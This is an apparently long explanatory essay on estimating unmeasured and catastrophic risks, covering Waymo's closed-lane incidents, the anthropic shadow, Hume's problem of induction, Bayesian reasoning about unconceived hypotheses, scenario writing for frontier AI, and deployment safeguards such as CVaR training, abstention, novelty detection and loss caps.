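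The crash is best described as the result of a known danger that Uber mishandled. The investigators concluded that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations. After the crash, Uber made two software changes that didn't require data on rarer events. The revised software kept the record of an object's movements when the object's label changed, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision.

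The NTSB named the human operator as the probable cause, because the operator had been looking at a phone and would probably have had time to react if attentive. It called this long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. So in this accident, too, the system changed the behaviour of someone around it. A safety estimate that assumed an attentive operator would have described a different distribution from the one in deployment.

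### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Knutsson, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). A year later, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted freeway driving in five of the company's 13 areas. Waymo's published injury figures exclude freeways, so they do not cover freeway closures.

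*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume on June 25.

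The problem returned in the autumn, with eight more entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, and the company then paused freeway driving nationwide. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department also considered a car that appeared to try to get past a highway patrol vehicle slowing down traffic.

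Roadworks are a routine part of freeway driving, although The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* refers to "unusual circumstances" in its summary of the company's position. The number of entries per mile may well have been low, but the 13 entries in the spring took place on only three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven entries on one day are weaker evidence about the failure rate than seven independent ones would be.

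The best explanation changes over time. In April, Waymo may have had little experience of how its cars would react to such closures. By October it had 13 recorded failures, a diagnosis and a remedy, so the later entries were failures to handle a known problem. The California department's spokesperson likewise noted that the latest incidents had followed restrictions and corrective actions after May 18.

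It is less certain how badly the last software update failed. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo released an update on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three cars entered a closed lane a few days later. But the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates what seems to be the same event to November 5, before the update. Whichever date is right, the eight earlier entries had already shown that the June remedy was not enough.

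Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven entries in the autumn. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if the entries had been independent, eleven without injury would be consistent with up to a 24% chance of injury per entry, at 95% confidence. A loss function that counts only injuries would give all eleven a loss of zero. The department instead considered what could have happened to construction workers in the closed lanes, and called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard". At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways, which removes any chance of meeting a freeway closure.

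### Records that end with the catastrophe

Waymo's failures left records because the cars, the company and the regulator all survived them. A worse failure can destroy its own record. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots keep their logs on board, and each has a 1% chance per month of falling into a river and losing its log. After 50 months, about 605 robots remain. Their logs cover 30,250 robot-months without a fall, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.01% per month, a hundredth of the true rate.

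This is survivorship bias, and an operator can correct it by counting the robots that started. An operator who knows that 395 are missing can easily recover the 1%. The same correction works for companies that close after a disaster or pilots who don't return, as long as someone else keeps a list. It wouldn't work for a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to keep the list.

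### The anthropic shadow

We use the geological record to estimate how often asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and other natural catastrophes happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that these estimates are biased, because only planets whose inhabitants survived have anyone to read such a record.

Let P be the probability that a catastrophe of a certain kind happened during some past period, and Q the probability that observers exist today despite one. Among planets that have observers today, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

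PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Take 1,000 planets like the early Earth, where the probability of a catastrophe (P) is 50% and the probability that observers still emerge after one (Q) is 10%. Catastrophes strike 500 planets, and observers emerge on 50 of those. If observers also emerge on all 500 planets that escaped, 550 planets have observers, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have a catastrophe on record. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, so does the share with a catastrophe on record, for any P below 100%. The "shadow" is the set of severe catastrophes that we could not find in our past because they would have prevented us from existing.

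*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, rejects this conclusion. Thomas accepts that we could never discover such a catastrophe in our own past, but denies that this biases our estimates the way survivorship bias does. A simple calculation shows how that can be true. Suppose we think P is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, with Q at 10% in both cases, and we find no catastrophe in our past.

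| Evidence | Probability if P is 50% | Probability if P is 5% | Shift in the odds towards 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers exist | 55% | 95.5% | 1.74-fold |
| No catastrophe on record, given that observers exist | 90.9% | 99.5% | 1.09-fold |
| Both together | 50% | 95% | 1.9-fold |

Our existence is evidence about P, because we are more likely to exist if catastrophes are rare. Including this evidence gives a 66% probability that P is 5%, the same probability a visitor would reach after watching the planet from a safe distance and seeing no catastrophe. Someone who takes our existence for granted uses only the middle row and gets 52%.

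The formula in *Anthropic Shadow* is still correct, but it gives how often survivors would find a catastrophe if P were known. We want to know how probable each value of P is, given what we have found. Our survival is evidence about P even though we could not have observed our own absence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had killed him.

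The surviving robots' logs are misleading because we pick those robots after we know they survived. A fleet of 1,000 would probably have some survivors even at a much higher risk, so the survival of a robot picked this way is almost no evidence about the risk. It would be real evidence of a low risk if we had picked the robot on the day of release and it was still working after 50 months.

The dispute is partly about which of these cases resembles ours. If Earth is the only planet that could have had observers, it is like a robot picked in advance, and Thomas's conclusion seems right. If there are billions of such planets, some would have observers whether P was 5% or 50%, and philosophers disagree about what follows. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were randomly chosen from all observers who actually exist, which gives the 1.09-fold shift, so the shadow returns. The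 self-indication assumption gives extra weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist, which restores the 1.9-fold shift. Both assumptions have consequences that many philosophers find hard to accept. For example, the self-indication assumption gives us a reason to believe in an enormous population of observers before we have looked for one.

Other evidence can avoid the problem. The Moon's craters record asteroid impacts in our part of the solar system, and that record doesn't depend on anyone having survived there. Smaller catastrophes on Earth also leave records, but using them to estimate the risk of the largest ones requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

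Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?*, used the date of Earth's formation to put an upper limit on how often cosmic events destroy planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region of space had much time to suffer one. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such events strike a planet like ours less than once in a billion years on average. The method works only for dangers that would also threaten other planets, so it sets no limit on the risk from a technology that exists only on Earth.

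## How can one reason about events nobody has conceived?

Survivors' records omit some past events, and even a complete record of the past would not include future ones. Using the past to predict the future requires assuming that the future will resemble it, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued nobody can justify.

### Hume's argument

Hume published the argument in 1739, and a simpler version in 1748. We can set it out in five steps.

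1. Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones.
2. We could justify that assumption only by logic or by experience.
3. Logic can't establish it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course. Bread might stop nourishing us tomorrow.
4. Experience can't establish it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on it.
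5. So nothing justifies the assumption.

Hume thought people would keep making predictions because they expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, without having an argument for it. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher, offered a practical defence. If the frequency of an event settles down in the long run, anyone who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually get it right, and if it never settles down, no other method will find a long-run frequency either. This offers some reassurance about a spam filter that handles billions of messages, but it doesn't help with a system whose worst failure would leave no later observations to correct the estimate.

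Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem in 1912 with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Taleb's *The Black Swan* uses a turkey that a butcher feeds for 1,000 days and then kills for Thanksgiving. By Laplace's rule of succession, the turkey's chance of coming to harm the next day is then only 1 in 1,002, the lowest estimate of its life, even though that is the day it dies.

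The turkey's ignorance is easier to remedy than the kind Hume described. The butcher knew the date of the slaughter, so the turkey could have avoided the surprise if it had been able to ask. Hume's argument also applies to the butcher, whose only reason to expect the knife to cut is past experience.

### The same assumption in learning theory

The theorems about empirical risk are deductive, so Hume would have accepted them. But they assume that the sample comes from the distribution the system will encounter in use, and Hume argued that nobody can prove such an assumption.

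Assuming that the distribution stays the same is milder than assuming that the future will look just like the past, since single cases can still vary as much as the distribution allows. Builders can test part of this assumption by comparing March's mail with April's. But they can't compare April's with May's until May, and anyone who infers from many stable months that May will be stable too is making the same assumption again.

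The assumption is also easy to make without noticing how much it excludes. Builders who assume that future mail will come from the same distribution rule out the effects of a new law, a war or an unheard-of type of fraud, even if they never thought of any of them.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, show what happens without any such assumption. Suppose a spam filter uses only three yes-or-no features of each message. The training data cover five of the eight possible kinds of message. The other three can be spam or not spam in 2³ = 8 ways. Whatever the filter predicts for them, it gets all three right in one of the eight ways, two right in three ways, one right in three ways, and none right in one. On average it gets half of them right, as does every other filter, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever the training data suggest.

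Hume argued that nobody can prove that learning from experience works. Wolpert showed that if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, learning does no better on them than guessing. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook proves a version that doesn't assume all labellings are equally likely. If the sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, then every learning method does badly on some distribution for which another function labels every input correctly. On that distribution, the method has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of one in eight or more.

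The weak point of Wolpert's version is the averaging. If all labellings are equally likely, the right answer for one kind of message carries no information about any other kind, so nobody would expect learning to succeed. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald gave a fuller reply in 2021, arguing that a learning method needs a model as one of its inputs and is justified relative to that model. If some simple rule separates spam from other mail and the cases are i.i.d., one can prove that a method that searches through the simple rules will probably find a good one. The proof doesn't require the method to work in every conceivable world.

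This seems right to me as an account of ordinary learning, but it moves the difficulty into the assumptions. The stated assumptions usually exclude an event that nobody has conceived of.

### A hypothesis that is not on the list

Bayesian reasoning works with degrees of belief, so it doesn't need a long record. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This method can't assess a hypothesis that is missing from the list, because it has no prior, or one that makes no predictions, because it has no likelihood.

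*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a running example. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for *Salmonella* with a strip. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. All five tests are positive. The likelihood of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, for a dirty one. If the inspector initially considered the two equally probable, he or she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is dirty.

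Then it occurs to the inspector that the strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case every test will be positive. This hypothesis predicts the result with certainty, but it was not on the list, so its prior was in effect zero. Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed covering such ideas with a "catch-all" hypothesis, which is true if none of the listed ones is. He advised against giving it a numerical prior, and the example shows why a number wouldn't help much. Suppose the catch-all starts at 1%. Its likelihood is the probability of five positive tests if none of the listed hypotheses is true, which depends on what is true instead. If that likelihood is 1, the catch-all's probability rises to 98%. If it is one in a million, the probability falls to 0.006%. Testing more dishes doesn't solve the problem, because the likelihood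 of each new result also depends on the unknown explanation.

### Making room for new ideas

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their solution open-minded Bayesianism. Most of the time, the inspector ignores the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on the list. The 99.9999% then means "if the kitchen is clean or dirty and I have overlooked nothing". When a new hypothesis turns up, the inspector separates it from the catch-all, gives it a prior as if it had been on the list from the start, and applies the old evidence to it. If contaminated strips get the same prior as the other two hypotheses, they become about 3,000 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Even with a prior of one in 1,000, their probability rises to 86%.

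Choosing this prior after seeing the evidence is dangerous because an inventive inspector could always propose that the results had to come out exactly as they did. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, and the inspector could propose a similar one after every new dish. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the method loses ordinary Bayesianism's guarantee that the reasoner's predictions will eventually approach those of the true hypothesis. Its remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. The hypothesis of contaminated strips would gain nothing from the five positive tests, and only later tests could raise its probability. This stops the inventive inspector but gives up much of what made the original proposal attractive.

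Economists have approached the problem through choice. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) point out that ordinary updating only removes possibilities, whereas discoveries add them. Columbus could have considered drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. Under their rule, a new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. If the inspector thinks of contaminated strips before testing anything and gives them 10%, a figure the rule doesn't determine, the clean and dirty kitchens each fall from 50% to 45%.

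Wenmackers and Romeijn also keep the old ratios fixed. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that this should not be a general requirement, because a new idea can favour one old hypothesis over another. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and become convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. Once you have thought of the party, an affair should seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship.

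The inspector is in the same position. Contaminated strips would make the tests worthless, but the kitchen would still be either clean or dirty. Before the inspector considered contamination, a dirty kitchen was 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one. If the chance of contamination is one in 1,000 whether the kitchen is clean or dirty, a dirty kitchen is now only about 1.3 times as probable as a clean one.

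A defender of the rule can reply that it concerns "clean with working strips" and "dirty with working strips", whose ratio is still 3.2 million. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold in models where new possibilities are incompatible with the old ones. But the inspector has to decide whether to close the restaurant, which depends on whether the kitchen is dirty.

Even the narrower rule can fail. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson borrow an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani about someone who believes that every ten-pence coin has a lion on the tails side. Before a toss, this person gives heads and the lion 50% each, but then realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If half of them do, the lion falls to 25% while heads stays at 50%, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two original possibilities changes. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision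 and belief extension*, responds that we should work out how the set of possibilities has changed before asking how to spread belief over it. Schipper (2025) shows that even a slight lack of confidence in one's prior can break the pattern that reverse Bayesianism predicts.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this kind is likely to exist. They also object to a catch-all that covers every possibility not already listed, because nobody can grasp the full set from which to subtract the known ones. But a person can suspect that the list is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson represent this suspicion in a decision table as a "subjective catch-all", marked with two question marks. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might think the plan better than doing nothing in every listed case, yet reject it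 because of the subjective catch-all.

The food inspector can use such a column without having thought of contaminated strips. Suppose that closing a clean restaurant causes a loss of 100 units, closing a dirty one causes none, and a conclusive second test by another method costs 1 unit. Under the listed hypotheses, the kitchen has about 3 chances in 10 million of being clean, so the second test is not worth buying. Now suppose the inspector reserves a 5% probability for some unidentified fault in the first test, and thinks the kitchen is equally likely to be clean or dirty in that case. Closing the restaurant at once then has an expected loss of 2.5 units, which is more than the second test costs, so the test is worth buying.

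The 5% still needs a basis. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at how often people have overlooked something in similarly new or complex situations. An inspector could count the past inspections that went wrong for a reason nobody had suspected. The inspector could also suspect that something has been overlooked this time, because five positive tests were very unlikely even in a dirty kitchen.

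The loss is harder to estimate. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who expect discoveries they can't yet imagine, and assign a utility to consequences that nobody can describe. In theories of this type, we can infer from people's choices how bad they expect the unknown to be, but not whether that expectation is justified.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Sometimes people have named a possible disaster but have failed to conceive of the mistake in their reasons for dismissing it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for this. Suppose a report calculates that the probability of a catastrophe X is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the argument in the report is sound. Writing A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

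P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This brings the total chance of catastrophe to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

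Retraction rates give some evidence of how often scientific papers are flawed. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model put the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions followed honest errors, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, included a bound of 2 in a billion per year on the risk that the machine would create a dangerous form of matter. The argument for that bound took about 30 steps. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

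The other number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, has almost no evidence behind it, and Ord and colleagues say it is the harder one to estimate. A machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so we would have to fall back on whatever we had reason to believe without the argument. To support a figure of one in 1,000 from experience, the rule of three would require about 3,000 comparable safety arguments that turned out to be flawed, with no catastrophe among them. Nobody has such a list, and for catastrophes that would kill everyone, it could include only cases where people survived.

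The total risk is very sensitive to the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw. With the chance of a flaw held at one in 1,000, a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe given a flaw makes the total one in 10,000. A one-in-a-million chance makes it 2 in a billion, hardly worse than the report's own figure.

The frequency of flaws and the danger when one occurs must also be based on the same definition of a flaw. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results, but most came from rounding and copying. Counting such slips makes flaws common and nearly harmless, while counting only fatal errors makes them rarer and more dangerous. Multiplying the frequency from one definition by the danger from the other gives a meaningless result.

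An oversight in a risk assessment may or may not change its conclusion. The New York collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored the bias in evidence gathered by survivors. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

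So the figure of one in a million is best read as an illustration. We can be more confident that, beyond a certain point, a smaller calculated risk provides almost no further reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. In the example above, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ lowers the total by only 0.1%.

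A second, independent argument helps much more. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that the collider was safe: any black holes should evaporate, stable ones could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge in an unlikely way, and certain dense stars would not have lasted this long if fast-growing black holes were possible. If each argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But all three rely on related physics, so their independence is as doubtful as it was for separately written versions of a program.

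Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say that no plausible mechanism connects the two, and that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the risks cancel. This argument works for the pencil, but people may disagree about whether a new technology has a plausible mechanism for causing disaster, and the formula can't settle that.

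### Disagreements about what a black swan is

The formula also works only for a specified event X, so it can allow for a flaw that nobody has thought of, but not for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Taleb holds that nobody can calculate the probability of a black swan, and that precise figures for remote risks do harm because people rely on them. His own estimates of the expected deaths from future wars are consistent with this, because he treats extreme events of a known kind that a power law can roughly describe as "grey swans".

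Aven's definition of a black swan depends on who knows what, and it leaves more room for calculation. It covers events that nobody knows about, events that only other people know about, and events that the assessors listed but dismissed as too improbable. The formula applies directly only to the last of these types, which would include a disaster at a particle collider.

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette argues that some of the largest events may be predictable because they come from a different mechanism than smaller ones, often a feedback that builds up before the event and can give a warning. For example, a pressure tank close to bursting gives off tiny cracking sounds at an increasing rate. Sornette calls such events dragon-kings. Extrapolating from a power law fitted to ordinary events can underestimate their size.

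The claim is easiest to accept for materials, because engineers can burst many similar tanks and check for the warning signs each time. It is harder to assess for financial crashes, which Sornette also tries to forecast, because crashes are few, their conditions differ, and traders may react to a published warning. A pattern that precedes crashes is also of little use if it often appears when no crash follows.

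*A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a paper by Hyunin Lee and colleagues for the 2025 ICLR conference on machine learning, argues that some black swans can occur even in an environment that never changes. People can misjudge how likely an event is or how bad it would be, and so treat a real danger as if it were impossible. This is the most hopeful of the four views for anyone who collects data, because a large enough sample from an unchanging environment will eventually contain the event.

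After a surprise, it can be hard to tell whether the risk had changed or people had misjudged it. The sellers of insurance on American mortgages may have misjudged a danger that had always been there, or looser lending may have made a nationwide fall in house prices more likely. Both could be true, and a longer record of house prices would have helped only with the misjudgement.

### Writing down disasters in advance

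Another response is to reduce the number of events that nobody has conceived. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a way to do this for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They argue that nobody has a complete list of the harms to look for in these systems. They contrast this with medicine, where regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it.

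Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and the loss for each scenario. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process repeats. In the paper's mathematical model, under certain assumptions about costs, this process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone.

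The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, time of day and wind direction, so each company can look up the buildings and workers it insures in the affected area.

However, the request that Carpenter and colleagues quote covers only the losses from the attack, not its likelihood. The precedent therefore supports estimating losses, which is the easier half of the proposal. Underwriters would have far less evidence for estimating the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster.

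Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, even though a vivid story feels more probable than a vague one. A scenario with ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, is about a thousand times less probable than the general event it illustrates. The underwriters therefore have to price the general event. Otherwise they will produce a tiny figure for one street corner in Atlanta and leave out the rest of the country. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should at least stop people from pricing their own stories. They also expect the exercise to reduce some fears, because a disaster may look less likely once someone has to explain each step that leads to it.

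Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

Comparing lists of scenarios made independently gives a rough idea of how many are missing. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 40 scenarios and the other 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it found half of all scenarios, there are about 100, of which the teams have listed 70. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in this way. With scenarios, the estimate will probably be too low, because people with similar training and reading tend to think of the same things. The estimate also can't include anything that neither team could have imagined.

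A scenario can begin with the harm rather than its cause. A planner in 1850 could not have described an atomic bomb, but could have asked how survivors would get food and water if an enemy destroyed a whole city in a day.

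## How should a system be released when its worst risks are unmeasured?

A company can spend months writing disaster scenarios and still not know how likely each one is or what it has left out. It then has to decide whether to release the system, and under what conditions. Several measures can help without an estimate of the true risk, because they act on what determines it.

| Measure | What it changes | What the builders need to know |
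|---|---|---|
| Training for bad cases | How the system behaves in those cases | The loss in each kind of bad case |
| Refusing unfamiliar cases | Which cases the system decides | How to recognise an unfamiliar case |
| Limiting the damage | The largest possible loss | What can enforce the limit |
| Releasing in stages | The number of decisions before the next review | That later stages will resemble earlier ones |

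### Training for bad cases

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours a program that does slightly better in common cases even if it does much worse in uncommon ones. The builders can instead minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few cases, which banking regulators call expected shortfall. For a level β, such as 0.99 for the worst 1%, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that

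CVaR_β = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

The best t is the loss that separates the worst cases from the rest. The second term adds the average amount by which losses in the worst cases exceed t. A training program can adjust t and the model together, so nobody has to identify the worst cases in advance.

Distributionally robust optimization is more general. The builders choose a set U of distributions that they might meet in use, and look for the function with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

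min over h of max over Q in U of E_Q[L(h(X), Y)].

Minimising CVaR is the special case where U contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each case by at most 1/(1 − β). For the worst 1% of cases, β is 0.99 and this limit is 100.

In the delivery robot example, program A has an average loss of 0.01 in dry weather and 0.05 in rain. Program B drives more slowly and has losses of 0.015 and 0.02. In the autumn test, which was 90% dry, A averages 0.014 and B 0.0155, so ordinary training selects A. If U contains every mix of dry and rainy weather, the worst mix for either program is constant rain, so robust training selects B without an estimate of how often it rains. B is the better choice over a year that is 60% dry and 39% rainy, because its losses in those conditions contribute 0.0168 to the true risk, compared with 0.0255 for A.

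The choice would have been the same whether snow causes a loss of 0 or 1,000. Both methods, when applied to a sample, weight each recorded loss and add up the results. They can give a recorded loss a much larger weight than usual, but a situation with no recorded loss adds nothing to the sum. In the catastrophe example, suppose the ordinary average of 0.01 comes from a loss of 1 on one decision in every hundred. After 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe, the estimated CVaR for the worst 1% is 1, while the true value is about 101. The estimate is too low by a factor of about a hundred, as the ordinary average was.

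The builders could add snow to U and assume the maximum loss of 1,000. But if they assume it for every program, the worst case is always snow, and training has no reason to prefer A or B. The National Academies warn that a single robust solution may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggest switching between models as conditions change. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe another option, which is to minimise the largest value of

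R(h, θ) − R*(θ),

where θ stands for the unknown conditions and R*(θ) is the lowest risk any program could reach in them. If every program would do equally badly in snow, snow adds nothing to this difference, and the choice depends on rain again. But calculating R*(θ) for snow also requires knowing something about snow.

A simulator can supply some of the losses that have not been observed. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, a program that takes recorded traffic and changes the movements of other vehicles until a self-driving system fails. The changes increased collisions by 376%, and retraining on the altered recordings then reduced collisions to 17.7% of cases. But AdvSim changes only how the recorded vehicles move, so it would not have produced a closed lane.

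### Refusing unfamiliar cases

A system can also decline to decide and hand the case to a person, which researchers call abstention or the reject option. If a handover carries a loss of c, the system should decide for itself only when the expected loss from its own decision is below c. This rule works well if the system can estimate that expected loss, but the estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar cases.

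Many classifiers measure their confidence by how far a case lies from the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this distance means little in regions without training data, where a very strange case can lie far from the boundary and get a confident answer. When the system has only milliseconds to react, too little time for a human to look at the case, they recommend that it stop.

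The safeguard has to catch almost every error the system makes. The National Academies compare the best image classifier they cite, with 97% accuracy on a standard benchmark, to a common safety target of one error in a billion. To close this gap, a safeguard would have to catch all but one in 30 million of the classifier's errors. By the rule of three, it would have to be tested on about 90 million errors and catch them all to show this. The real gap is wider, because the 97% counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's top five guesses, and its first guess was right about 84% of the time.

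Si Liu, Risheek Garrepalli, Thomas Dietterich and colleagues proved in 2018 that a detector can come with a guarantee. Their builders have n cases that contain only known kinds, and n unlabelled cases in which an unknown kind ("alien") makes up a share α. The detector scores every case for strangeness. Let F₀(s), F_m(s) and F_a(s) be the shares of known, mixed and alien cases that score at most s. Since the mixture contains only known and alien cases,

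F_a(s) = [F_m(s) − (1 − α)F₀(s)] / α.

The builders can measure everything on the right if they know α. So they can estimate how many aliens would slip below any threshold, even if they never identify a single one. They then choose a threshold that should miss, say, 5% of aliens. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share missed is at most ε higher than this target, provided that

n > (1/2ε²) × ((2 − α)/α)² × ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))).

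For an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, this takes about 315,000 cases in each sample if aliens make up 10% of the mixture, 35 million if they make up 1%, and 3.5 quadrillion if they make up one in a million.

The guarantee requires an upper limit on α, and it requires future aliens to be of the same sort as those already in the mixture. If the unlabelled cases also came from autumn, the guarantee would not cover snow. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If aliens get the same scores as known cases, a threshold that catches 95% of aliens will also flag 95% of everything else.

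Later results have been less encouraging. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect unknown cases reliably in general if those cases may overlap with known ones. They also proved that learning can fail even without overlap unless further conditions hold. Dietterich describes an experiment with a network that had learned six categories of image. When it processed images from four new categories, it placed most of them near the centre of its internal map and others among the known categories, so its features could not separate the new images from the known ones. Larger models trained on more varied data do much better, but Dietterich concludes that "no method can guarantee to detect all novelty".

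The National Academies add that novelty detection relies on the training data varying in every way that new cases will, which nobody can check before deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) therefore treats detection as one of several methods that developers need throughout a system's life.

### Limiting the damage

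If every loss lies between 0 and B, the true risk cannot exceed B under any distribution. Lowering B therefore lowers the worst possible risk, even when nobody can estimate how likely each loss is.

A customer-service agent might be able to issue refunds from an account containing a million dollars. If the bank blocks refunds above $50 and any refund that would take the day's total above $5,000, the agent can't lose more than $5,000 a day through refunds, even if every decision is wrong. If the staff check the account once a week, the loss before they notice is at most $35,000. They can calculate this limit without estimating how likely customers are to find a trick that fools the agent.

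A clean test narrows the range further. The table leaves out ordinary mistakes and gives upper bounds on the risk per decision from catastrophes.

| Largest possible loss | Bound before any test | 95% bound after 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.003 |

Cutting the largest loss to a hundredth lowers the figures in the last column as much as collecting 100 times as many clean decisions would. Under Hoeffding's inequality, matching that cut would take 10,000 times as many. The figures in the last column depend on the test resembling use, but those in the middle column hold under any distribution shift.

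The limit has to cover the harm in question. A cap on refunds won't stop the agent from giving a customer's address to a stalker. Something other than the agent also has to enforce the limit, and the enforcement can fail. If the bank's block failed once in 10,000 refunds and the agent could then empty the account, the bound on the risk per refund would rise from $50 to about $150.

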